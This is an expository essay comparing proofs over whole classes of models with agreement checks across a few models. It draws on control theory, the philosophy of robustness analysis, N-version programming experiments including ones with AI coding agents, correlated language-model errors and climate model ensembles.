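# Proving a Property over a Whole Class of Models versus Checking It across a Few

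## What a result proved in a model says about the world

A mathematical model lets people work out how a system will behave without testing the system itself. Engineers use models of aircraft to design controllers, epidemiologists use models of outbreaks to compare policies, and some AI researchers hope to use models of the world to prove that an AI system will do no harm. A result proved this way is true of the model, but every model simplifies, and whether the result also holds for the real aircraft, outbreak or AI system depends on those simplifications.

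There are two ways to rely less on those simplifications. One is to replace the claim that a single model is right with a weaker assumption, such as that a certain quantity is positive, and prove the result for every model compatible with it. The other is to build a few models that simplify in different ways and see whether they agree. Control engineers have developed a discipline of proving results over whole sets of models. Where nobody can write down such a set, researchers more commonly look for agreement among a few models, and philosophers of science still dispute how much evidence this agreement provides.

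### Models, idealizations and properties

A *world model* is a mathematical description of how a system and its surroundings behave, used to predict the effects of actions. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) use the term for a model that answers questions about the consequences of any given AI output. Machine learning researchers often use it more loosely. In *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) describes an internal representation that a system uses to interpret its environment and anticipate how it may change. Such a representation can predict well and still be a poor basis for proof, because it often doesn't include the operating assumptions and error limits that a safety argument needs. After surveying 163 works, Yu (2026) similarly concludes in *Towards Safe World Models* that predictive accuracy alone does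 not establish safety. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) therefore calls for learned models that people can also analyse formally.

An *idealization* is an assumption that the modeller knows or suspects is false but makes to keep the model tractable. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Models in Science*, Frigg and Hartmann (2025) distinguish leaving a feature out from distorting it. A model of the planets that tracks only their positions leaves out their other properties but need not contain anything false. A model of a skater on frictionless ice is false because real ice has a little friction. Using the frictionless result is reasonable if the skater's motion gets steadily closer to it as friction decreases. Some idealizations lack this justification because the system's behaviour at the ideal limit differs in kind from its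 behaviour anywhere near that limit.

In *Feedback Control Theory*, a textbook on automatic control, Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum (1990) distinguish the real system from three successive models of it. An engineer first imagines ideal parts, such as perfect masses and resistors, then writes the equations that natural laws give for those parts, then simplifies the equations until they are manageable. Each stage can introduce idealizations. Going from the simplified equations back to the hardware always takes what Doyle and colleagues call a "leap of faith", which good technique makes more manageable but cannot remove.

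A *property* is the precise claim to be established, such as "the level settles" or "harm has probability at most 1%". *Formal verification* uses mathematical proof, usually by computer, to establish that a system has a property. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the usual procedure. A verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property, and returns yes or no. A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, a run of the system in which the property fails. Logicians write a "yes" as M ⊨ P, "model M satisfies property P". A "yes" holds under assumptions about the environment, which verifiers often make explicit by adding the environment as a separate term (*Trustworthy AI*, 2020).

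### A tank and a valve

Take a tank of water whose level a controller holds by means of a valve. A positive command lets water in and a negative one lets it out. In the model, the level changes at a rate of b times the command, where b is a positive number that depends on the tank and the valve. The controller sets the command to −k times the error, which is the level minus its target, and k is a positive number that the engineer picks. The property is that the level settles, meaning that the error shrinks to zero as time goes on. Writing e for the error and t for time:

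de/dt = −bk·e, and therefore e(t) = e(0)·exp(−bkt).

Suppose nobody has measured b. An engineer who has chosen k = 1 might try b = 1, 2 and 3, and would find that after one unit of time the error has fallen to 37%, 14% and 5% of its starting value. In all three models the level settles. This is a *few-model check*: testing the property separately in a small number of concrete models. (The case b = k = 1 is, in other notation, what Doyle and colleagues offer as the simplest possible example of a loop that brings an output to a new target.)

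The formula shows more than the three trials do. If b and k are positive, then −bk is negative, and an exponential with a negative rate goes to zero, so the level settles for every positive b. This argument is a *proof over a class*. A *model class* is the set of all models that satisfy stated assumptions, and the one here is infinite. Engineers often build a class around one best guess, the *nominal model*, which for the tank might be b = 2.

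With S(b) standing for "the level settles when the valve constant is b", the two results are:

- few-model check: S(1) and S(2) and S(3);
- proof over the class: for every b, if b > 0 then S(b).

The lower line does not follow logically from the upper one. If the tank's controller instead corrects the level once a minute and holds the valve still in between, each correction multiplies the error by 1 − bk. With k = 0.5, the values b = 1, 2 and 3 give multipliers of 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and the level settles in all three models. At b = 4 the multiplier is −1 and the level swings above and below its target for ever; at b = 5 the swings grow. The general claim is therefore false, even though the few-model check passes. For this tank, the level settles exactly when bk lies between 0 and 2.

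The order of the quantifiers matters too. The engineer has to fix k without knowing b, so she needs one k that works for every b in the class. Showing that for every b there is some k that works is a weaker result. Doyle and colleagues define robustness in the stronger sense, calling a controller robust with respect to a characteristic if that characteristic holds for every system in the set. In the philosophy of science, *robustness analysis* instead means asking whether a result holds across differing models.

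### What can be uncertain

The proof for every positive b removes the assumption that the engineer knows b, but no other assumption. If the tank has a slow leak that drains the level at a constant rate d, the level settles d/(bk) below its target. The error then does not go to zero, so the property is false for every b. Neither the proof nor testing more values of b in the original equation could have revealed this, because no model in the class includes a leak.

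*Parametric uncertainty* means that the equations are right but some of their coefficients, such as the constant b or the damping of a spring, are known only to lie within certain ranges. *Unmodeled dynamics* are behaviour of the real system that the nominal equations leave out, such as the time water takes to travel down a pipe or the sloshing of the surface. A long enough delay can destabilize the tank even when b is known exactly. Doyle and colleagues hold that every model for feedback design should make some allowance for unmodeled dynamics. The resulting classes of models can be very wide. One in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lectures on Dynamic Systems* includes models of arbitrarily large order, with any number of extra internal variables, and so greatly overstates the uncertainty of an engineer who is unsure only about a few coefficients.

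The form of the equations may also be in doubt. If water also drains through a hole in the bottom, the outflow grows roughly as the square root of the depth, and no choice of b in the original equation reproduces that. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the example of forecasting whether an asteroid will strike the Earth. Measuring positions and masses more precisely does not settle whether the other planets can be left out of the model.

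Finally, some probabilities can be measured and others can't. A manufacturer could learn from records of many similar valves that a valve sticks on, say, one command in a thousand, but nobody has comparable records for whether the building's next owner will re-plumb the tank. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) proposed the word "risk" for the measurable case, where people know the distribution of outcomes over a group of instances, and "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable one, where the situation is usually too singular to belong to such a group. *Knightian uncertainty* has come to mean uncertainty to which nobody assigns a single probability. It differs from what reliability engineers call *epistemic* uncertainty, which is the assessor's doubt as opposed to chance in the system's behaviour, and which they often do quantify.

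A model can represent Knightian uncertainty by listing possibilities without assigning them probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest doing this for human behaviour, which is too complicated to predict in a form that anyone could inspect. The world model would specify a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would have to confirm the property for every behaviour in the set. This is again a proof over a class, but a set large enough to be credible may include many behaviours that no person would exhibit. Seshia and colleagues expect that, in heavy city traffic, such a set would produce so many spurious failures that the verification would be useless in practice.

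### The warrant a result gives

The *warrant* of a result is the reason it gives for believing the claim about the world. Zou similarly describes safety assurance as building justified confidence that a system will operate acceptably safely in its intended setting. A proof over a class provides warrant through this argument: every member of the class has the property, the real system behaves like some member of the class, and so the real system has the property. The proof establishes the first premise, but measurement, physical knowledge and judgment have to support the second. A check across a few models instead needs the premise that the models represent the real system well enough, or differ enough in their errors, for their agreement to count as evidence.

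Software shows how the argument from proof can go wrong. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that run across several computers and have machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, including some that crashed servers. None were in the core protocols, although the team looked specifically for protocol bugs and spent more than eight months searching. The bugs were in the specifications, in the code connecting the verified part to the rest of the machine, and in auxiliary tools. This is fairly strong evidence that the proofs kept bugs out of the protocols, and equally strong evidence that they did not guarantee that the whole system would work.

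### A bound on the total risk

Probability theory puts a number on how far the two premises can carry a safety claim. Suppose someone has proved that in every model of a class the probability of violating the property is at most β. Let α be the probability that the real system lies outside the class. Ord and colleagues start from the rule that splits the probability of a catastrophe according to whether the argument against it is sound. Applied to membership of the class, the same rule gives:

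P(violation) = P(violation | inside)·(1 − α) + P(violation | outside)·α.

The proof caps the probability of violation inside the class at β. It holds for every member, so nobody has to say which members are likelier than others. About systems outside the class the proof is silent, and the only safe ceiling there is 1. So

P(violation) ≤ β(1 − α) + α ≤ β + α.

If the chance of a violation inside the class is at most β = 0.1%, and the chance that the system lies outside the class is α = 5%, the total risk is at most 5.1%. Tightening the proof to β = 0.01% lowers this bound to 5.01%, and proving that violation is impossible inside the class lowers it only to 5%. Halving α while β stays at 0.1% lowers it to 2.6%. Once β is well below α, more work on the proof does little to lower the bound unless it also widens the class.

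Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, derive the same expression for an expert who is fairly sure that a component's failure probability is below some figure. To justify a bound of one in a thousand, the expert must be 99.91% confident that the true probability is below one in ten thousand. They call the result "very conservative" because it assumes that the component is certain to fail if the expert's claim is false. Ord and colleagues instead estimate the probability of a catastrophe if the argument against it is flawed. In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, in which case the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The total probability is just over one in a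 million, which is far below the conservative bound of about one in a thousand but still about a thousand times the report's figure. The estimate for the flawed case needs separate support, since the proof cannot provide it.

The chance that the model is wrong can also grow over time. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a world model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1% and 100 steps, this lower bound is about 90%.

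All of this requires a figure for α, or at least a ceiling on it, but Knight would often have refused to put a probability on whether the real system belongs to the class. Without a ceiling below 100%, the bound rules nothing out, and we can say only that the risk is at most β if the system lies in the class. Where people can run the system repeatedly, experience helps a good deal. Bishop and colleagues calculate that an expert who is 95% confident that the failure probability is below 0.05% must at first allow for a risk of about 5%. Fifty demands on the system without a failure cut that to under 0.09%, provided the trials represent real use and someone would have noticed any failure. Further success brings the figure closer to 0.05%, but the expert's stated beliefs alone can't justify a figure below that.

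## What agreement among a few models can show

When nobody can write down a class of models that plausibly contains the real system, people usually compare a few models instead. Suppose that three models of an outbreak simplify it in different ways, and that all three imply R, "closing the schools will end the outbreak". The inference is then:

M₁ ⊨ R, M₂ ⊨ R and M₃ ⊨ R; therefore R.

This is not valid as it stands, because everything before "therefore" concerns models and R concerns a real outbreak. Adding the premise that at least one of the models is true makes it valid. A weaker, probabilistic version needs only the premise that the models were less likely to agree on R if R is false. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

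odds on R afterwards = odds on R before × P(all models imply R | R true) / P(all models imply R | R false).

Statisticians call the fraction the *likelihood ratio*. If it equals 1, the agreement is no evidence at all.

The modern discussion began with *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), by the ecologist Richard Levins. Levins estimated that a faithful model of an evolving community might take 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, many of which would each take a lifetime to measure. He proposed using several simpler models that share a biological assumption but simplify differently. If they give similar results, Levins wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". His main example was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning they tolerate a wide range of conditions. One model had a few distinct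 habitats, and another had a continuous range of environments. Both left out genetics, so Levins added a third with a single gene in two variants. All three supported the claim.

### When one of the models is true

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, objected that agreement among models does not confirm anything about the world. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, sets out their argument as three cases. A scientist may know that at least one model is true, know that all of them are false, or not know whether any is true. Agreement guarantees the shared result R only in the first case.

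That scientist doesn't have to know which model it is. If M₁, M₂ or M₃ is true and each implies R, then R follows whichever it is. A proof over a class has the same logic, with the whole class in place of the three models. The two methods differ in how easy it is to believe that the true model is in the set. For the tank whose valve constant b nobody has measured, trying b = 1, 2 and 3 would require the premise that b is exactly 1, 2 or 3, which is almost certainly false. The proof for every positive b requires only that b is positive, and anyone can check that by opening the valve and watching the level rise. The infinite set makes the premise much easier to believe, but someone then has to prove R for members that nobody will ever examine one by one. (For some classes, theorems show that checking a finite number of well-chosen members is enough.)

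A small set of models can also be exhaustive if each model is broad enough. A tank either has a constant leak or has none, and in both cases the water level eventually settles, though not always on target. Fuller and Schulz (2021), in *Idealizations and Partitions*, defend robustness analysis for roughly this kind of case, where the idealizations together cover every possibility. But the set is exhaustive only under the assumptions that all the models share. Here, both cases assume that water travels down the pipe quickly. If it takes long enough, the level may never settle, with or without a leak.

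If all the models are false, their agreement doesn't guarantee that the shared result is true. In the leaking tank example, every value of b in the original equation gives the same wrong answer. Weisberg observes that the critics can press this objection further, since scientists turn to robustness analysis precisely because all their models are idealized.

Literal truth is a very demanding standard, though. Dethier points out in *The Unity of Robustness* that Newtonian physics and general relativity contradict each other, yet both give extremely accurate answers about a wide range of phenomena. A model with false assumptions can still be right about R. But replacing "at least one model is true" with "at least one model is right about R" would make the argument circular, because once all the models imply R, the new premise is true exactly when R is true. The premise has to be something that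 people can check without already knowing R, such as that the valve responds within certain limits.

If nobody knows whether the set contains a true model, the probability of R is still at least the probability that some member is true, because R is true whenever some member is. This lower limit is the 1 − α from the bound on total risk, where α was the chance that the real system lies outside the class. R can be more probable than this, as Dethier notes, because it may be true even if every model is false. Dethier reads an earlier paper by Houkes and Vaesen as wrongly treating 1 − α as an upper limit, so that agreement could never raise confidence in R above confidence in the family of models. But any confidence above 1 − α has to come from evidence about the case where every model is false.

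Even checking every value of one parameter does not by itself show that a result is true of the real world. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, illustrate this with Schelling's model of segregation, in which households from two groups move around a checkerboard. The board ends up segregated even if each household wants only a third of its neighbours to be like itself. A later version lets households look further than the adjacent squares. Suppose some result held for every possible range of vision. A modeller could conclude that it is true of a real city only with some reason to believe that one of those ranges makes the model correct, but a city differs from a checkerboard in many ways besides how far people look.

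### What varying the assumptions can rule out

Several of the replies to Orzack and Sober give up the inference to R itself and defend a narrower conclusion, that R follows from a particular cause. Weisberg's example is a model of predators and prey. With V for the number of prey and P for the number of predators,

dV/dt = rV − aVP and dP/dt = caVP − mP,

where r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, a is the rate of capture and c is the rate at which captured prey become new predators. Setting both equations to zero gives the average numbers over time: m/(ac) prey and r/a predators. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so it leaves more prey and fewer predators. Ecologists call this the Volterra principle.

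The basic model also implies that both populations oscillate for ever. That result disappears when the modeller adds a limit on how many prey the environment can support, but the Volterra principle still holds. It also holds when predators can become full. Weisberg then looks for what these models have in common and concludes that, other things being equal, a general pesticide will help the prey and harm the predators if the number of predators depends mostly on the growth rate of the prey and the number of prey depends mostly on the death rate of the predators.

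On Weisberg's account, the agreement identifies this claim but does not confirm it. The confirmation comes from such equations' record of success in representing real populations, which Weisberg calls "low-level confirmation". Applying the claim to a particular lake then requires evidence that the common structure is present there and that nothing overrides it. This works well for the assumptions in the "if" clause, since somebody has to check them. It is much less helpful with a false assumption that all the models share and nobody has listed. Only "other things being equal" or general trust in the equations covers such an assumption, and comparing the models will not expose it.

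Weisberg and Reisman later obtained the Volterra principle from simulations of individual animals, apparently adding to the variety of models that agree on it. Houkes and Vaesen replied that the modellers had used the principle to test those simulations, discarding a version that failed to show it in favour of a more sophisticated one that did. Agreement that modellers have selected for in this way is no evidence. Räz (2017) shows that the principle holds in a more general model as long as average abundance coincides with the relevant equilibrium. This result seems to merit more weight because it states a condition rather than listing examples that agree.

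Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010) argue that agreement shows somewhat more. They separate a model's core assumptions about causes, C, from its *tractability assumptions*, T, which are made only so that the mathematics can be solved. If C and T₁ together imply a result R, R might be an artefact of T₁. If C also implies R when combined with T₂ or T₃, this is less likely, and we should be more confident that C produces R. Their argument requires the models' results to be independent of one another once we know whether R is true. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that they can't be, because the models share C, so learning that C and T₁ imply R gives us more reason to expect that C and T₂ do too.

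Harris compares the models with bathroom scales. If several scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, the best explanation is that the person weighs that much, since the weight acts on every scale. The end of a real outbreak does not act on a model of it in a comparable way, so the truth of R does not by itself explain why the models agree. A reply, *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, accepts Harris's criticism of the independence condition but argues that a small increase in confidence doesn't require that condition. High confidence does require showing that R is independent of every false assumption.

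Levins's own paper includes an example of an assumption that escaped this kind of test. The logistic equation, a standard model of population growth, implies that a species with a higher growth rate r has a smaller average population. So does a very different model with many species of predators and prey. Levins traced both results to the fact that, in both models, a high r makes a population grow faster when it is small but also crash faster when it is too large. Nobody had meant r to include the speed of a crash. Adding steady losses at a rate p to the logistic equation gives an equilibrium population of K(1 − p/r), which rises with r (K is the population that the environment can support). Levins concluded that nobody could assert the original result as a biological fact, even though two models agreed on it.

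McLoone, Orzack and Sober renewed the criticism in 2025. They argue that whether a model implies R is a matter of logic, and standard probability theory assumes that people already know all logical truths, so under that theory a modeller learns nothing by deriving R. Lehtinen (2026), in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, answers that real modellers don't already know what their assumptions imply and can rationally change their minds when they find out. This seems right, but it is a modest defence, because Lehtinen accepts that such derivations confirm nothing empirically unless evidence already supports some of the models' components or other results. Even then, Lehtinen says, the eventual confirmation ranges from very weak to slightly stronger than it would have been anyway. A false assumption shared by every model weakens the confirmation further but, in Lehtinen's view, does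 not cancel it.

### Witnesses who may have agreed beforehand

Schupbach (2018) starts from rival explanations rather than independence. When the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water in 1827, a vital drive in the pollen was one possible explanation. Inorganic particles moved in the same way, which ruled out that explanation but not the molecular one. For Schupbach, a further detection of a result supports a hypothesis if the hypothesis predicts that detection and a rival not yet ruled out predicts that it will fail. Winsberg applies this to climate models. A simulation might imply that doubling carbon dioxide eventually warms the Earth by more than 2 °C only because of its coarse grid or its simplified treatment of clouds. Modellers can change each of these to see whether the result still holds.

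Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, doubts that this carries over to models that contradict one another. He imagines two rooms of people who all name the same murderer. In Room A, exactly one person saw the murder, and nobody has colluded. The more people name the suspect, the more likely it is that the witness is among them, so their agreement is good evidence. But this agreement doesn't meet Schupbach's conditions, which require a hypothesis that explains all the testimony, because the investigator already knows that the people can't all be witnesses. In Room B, either everyone saw the murder or nobody did, and they have all committed to giving the same answer, so the testimony adds nothing after the first person has spoken.

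Room A corresponds to a scientist who knows that one of the models is true, and Room B to a set of models with a shared idealization that determines the answer. Schupbach's method can rule out, one at a time, the idealizations that modellers vary as explanations of R. But agreement is just as likely if R comes from something all the models share as it is if R is true, so adding more models with the same idealization can't provide evidence against that explanation.

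Dethier nevertheless argues that agreement among models deserves the same treatment as agreement among experiments. Experiments can share a faulty instrument, and the same probability formula covers both cases. The joint likelihood ratio for two reports, E₁ and E₂, is the product of their separate ratios and a third factor, which compares how strongly the reports are correlated if the hypothesis is true with how strongly they are correlated if it is false. A shared idealization lowers this factor. Dethier is right that none of this is specific to models, and also grants that the factor is often very hard to estimate for them.

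### What a shared idealization does to the odds

Suppose R has a prior probability of one half and each model is right 80% of the time, whether R is true or false. If one model implies R, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. If five models are independent in the required sense and all imply R, the ratio is 4⁵ = 1,024, and the probability of R rises to 99.9%.

Now allow a 10% chance that some shared idealization forces the answer R in every model, regardless of the truth. With probability 90% the models are independent as before. For n models that all imply R, the likelihood ratio becomes

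(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8ⁿ) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2ⁿ).

| Models that all imply R | Ratio if independent | Ratio with a 10% chance of a forced answer | Resulting probability of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.9 | 75% |
| 2 | 16 | 5.0 | 83% |
| 3 | 64 | 5.2 | 84% |
| 4 | 256 | 4.6 | 82% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 3.9 | 80% |
| 10 | about 1 million | 2.0 | 66% |
| 20 | about 1 trillion | 1.1 | 52% |

For five models the ratio falls from 1,024 to about 3.9, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than the result of a single model that is certainly free of the idealization. The ratio peaks at about 5.2 with three models and then declines. Models that are right 80% of the time should sometimes disagree even when R is true, so the more models agree without exception, the more likely it is that the answer was forced. That probability rises from 10% to 40% after five agreeing models and to 67% after ten.

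Gunn and colleagues (2016) found the same pattern in unanimous evidence generally. If a police line-up has even a small chance of being biased, unanimous identifications by more and more witnesses eventually make it less likely that they have picked the right person.

A model that implies the opposite of R can therefore strengthen the case for R. If the other four models imply R, no shared idealization can have forced that result in all five. The likelihood ratio is then 4⁴/4 = 64, and the probability of R is 98%, compared with 80% when all five imply R.

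The ratio declines only because the models sometimes miss a true R. If they erred only when R was false, the ratio would keep rising with each new model but never pass 10. In general, if the chance of a forced answer is q, the models all imply R with probability at least q even when R is false, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/q, however many models there are and however accurate they are. With q = 1%, five of the 80% models give a ratio of about 32, well above 3.9 but far below 1,024.

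Once there are three or four models of the same kind, reducing q is therefore a better use of effort than adding more. This can be done by building a model without the suspect idealization or by testing whether the existing models can give a different answer. Climate scientists do the latter with control runs, which Lehtinen describes. They remove the rise in carbon dioxide from a model and change nothing else, and the model then typically fails to reproduce the observed warming of about 1 °C. The shared simplifications therefore don't produce the warming on their own, although they might still exaggerate the effect of the carbon dioxide. Where nobody can run such a test, q has to be estimated from how often separately built models have turned out to be wrong together.

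## How often separately built models fail together

Separately built models can fail together even if their builders have never met, because some cases are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked this out for *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program from one specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority output wins. Let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers, out of everyone the project might have hired, whose version would fail on input x. If the versions come from that population at random, then over the inputs that arise in use:

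P(one version fails) = mean of θ

P(two versions both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

If two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail would be (mean of θ)². This is true only if θ has no variance, meaning that every input is equally hard.

Suppose that each model fails half the time on 1% of cases and never on the rest. Each model then fails 0.5% of the time. Two models fail together 0.25% of the time, which is 100 times the 0.0025% that independence predicts. A majority vote among three such models is no better than one model, because at least two of the three fail half the time on the hard cases. If 30% of models failed on each hard case, the vote would fail on 22% of those cases, and if 70% failed, it would fail on 78%. Voting therefore reduces errors on cases that most models get right and increases them on cases that most get wrong. A case on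 which every model fails has the same effect as a shared idealization that forces the answer.

All this assumes that both versions come from the same population. If they come from two populations, A and B, the probability of joint failure is the mean of θ_A·θ_B, which can be lower than independence predicts if the inputs that are hard for A are easy for B. Models that look very different can therefore still offer little protection if they tend to fail on the same inputs.

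### Programs written from one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared 241 outputs per test with those of a trusted reference program.

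The programs were very reliable individually, and 23 passed more than 99.9% of the tests. But about half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when the computer rounds. More than one checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, forgetting about 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blame neither fault on the specification. Some faults appeared in programs from both universities, and the version by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several shared faults.

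Knight and Leveson suggest that testing catches one-off mistakes more easily than common misconceptions, so it may have made the surviving faults more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the resulting trade-off, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would not reduce shared faults much.

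Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered them. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment forty years later with AI systems in place of the students. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests.

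| Result on one million tests | Knight and Leveson (students) | Ron and colleagues (AI agents) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests that two or more programs would fail if independent | about 126 | 115 |
| Tests that two or more programs did fail | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures of a single program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures of a majority vote among three | 37 | 131 |

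In both experiments, the programs clearly did not fail independently. (The students' averages are calculated from Knight and Leveson's published counts, and a vote fails whenever at least two of the three programs do.) Voting still cut failures about nineteenfold for the students' programs but only threefold for the agents', although the agents' programs were better on average. Much of the threefold gain came from outvoting a single bad program that failed 10,469 tests. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures, not far above the average of 131 for a vote. Of all possible groups of three, 68% never failed, but the rest failed about 416 tests each on average. The most common mistake, which appeared in all three programming languages, was to compute the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them. Ron and colleagues call their results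 the strongest evidence yet that N-version programming with agents is useful. It seems to help mainly against the occasional bad program, and much less against a mistake that many agents make.

Comparing two programs can also be useful without a vote. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two programs control the slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ too much. Such a system misses an error only if both programs fail at once. Averaged over all pairs, two of the students' programs failed together on about 13 tests in a million. That is far more than the 0.4 expected if they failed independently, but far less than the 702 for a single program.

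Such a benefit is harder to claim for software that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability such software needs. Joint failures would be too rare to count, so engineers would have to assume the most important number in the safety argument instead of measuring it.

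### Errors that language models share

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested the same idea on many more tasks. Twelve language models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded the 41% of solutions that failed a few basic tests. For the rest, they estimated an average reliability of 0.88 for a single solution and 0.91 for a majority vote among five. This increase was 44% of the gain expected if the solutions had failed independently, and the share fell to 24% when all five came from the same model. Asking for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. The researchers excluded problems that were very easy or very hard for language models, and several of their models were small or old, so the percentages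 may not hold for the strongest current systems.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined which wrong answers models choose, using one collection of 349 models, another of 71, and 20 models that rated résumés. Pairs of models agreed substantially even when both were wrong, and more accurate models agreed more. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. Models from different companies can therefore still make the same errors. Some of the agreement among accurate models could come from mistakes in the answer key, because models that gave the same correct answer would both be marked wrong.

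In code, however, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive patterns of failure. One study measured whether two wrong models choose the same wrong answer, and the other measured whether two programs fail the same tests. Neither study settles whether errors will become more or less alike as models improve.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that erred on questions about Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. A majority vote ignores dissent, which is informative here because at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Accepting only unanimous answers would therefore mean accepting a wrong one on at most 1.6% of all questions, though it would leave many others undecided.

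Letting models consult one another can make shared errors worse. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a model adopts another system's wrong answers more readily when they resemble the errors it tends to make itself. An adviser that errs in similar ways does more damage than one that errs equally often but in different ways.

### Why the spread of an ensemble does not bound its error

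Climate scientists compare numerical predictions, so they can average their models as well as count votes. Suppose that each model's error has standard deviation σ and that any two models' errors have correlation ρ. The typical error of the average of n models is then

σ·√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n),

which approaches σ√ρ, not zero, as n grows. Knutti, Furrer and colleagues, in *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models*, studied 23 models from 16 institutions. For present-day temperatures, they estimate that half the typical error would remain even in the average of infinitely many models of the same quality. That corresponds to ρ = 0.25, at which five models cut the error to 63% of its original size, ten to 57% and 22 to 53%. If the errors were independent, 22 models would cut it to 21%. Knutti and colleagues indeed saw considerable improvement only up to about five models and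 almost none after ten.

Averaging models still helps. Over several generations of climate models, the average has matched present-day observations of most quantities better than any single model. For temperature, though, the average of a few good models did better than the average of all the models.

The spread of the models' predictions, which people often read as a measure of how wrong the models might be, reflects only the part of the error that the models don't share. The typical spread is σ√(1 − ρ), which is 87% of the typical error for ρ = 0.25 and only 32% for ρ = 0.9. If every model had the same error, there would be no spread, however large the error. Jewson and Hawkins (2009), in *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty*, therefore judged that the true range of possible future climates was probably wider than the spread. Knutti and colleagues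 add that each modelling centre usually submits only its best model, so nobody has deliberately explored the extremes.

Shared ancestry is one reason the errors are correlated. *Climate model genealogy* found that most models in the fifth international comparison closely resembled their predecessors, and that some had also exchanged code. *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (Kuma and colleagues, 2023) identified 12 main families among 167 models (Eos's count). Models in the same family often behave alike, so a simple average gives a large family a lot of weight for what may be one set of assumptions.

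Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022) reports that about 18% of sixth-generation models implied that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 5 °C, and that 27% were more sensitive than any fifth-generation model. Many of these models reproduced past temperatures poorly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) therefore stopped weighting all models equally and drew on historical temperatures and other evidence, which lowered projected further warming by 2100 by 15% to 29%. Part of the increase in sensitivity may have come from which model families had the most members, since Kuma and colleagues found that weighting by family reduces the difference between the two generations.

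Some of the models that the IPCC discounted may have been right. Aris (2026), in *The world is on track to warm 25% more*, describes a study in which Gergana Gyuleva and colleagues at ETH Zurich found that natural variability had held down measured warming between 1981 and 2014, the period earlier researchers had used to grade the models. Gyuleva's team corrected for this and also compared the models with satellite measurements of radiation. Their best estimate of the short-term warming from doubled carbon dioxide is 2.25 °C, compared with the IPCC's 1.8 °C. Gyuleva says that this needs confirmation, and Drew Shindell of Duke University is not yet convinced that radiation trends are a good way to judge models. If the study is right, the screening left models that are wrong together, because it selected them all for matching the same unusually cool decades. Runs of the seventh generation of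 models began in spring 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026).

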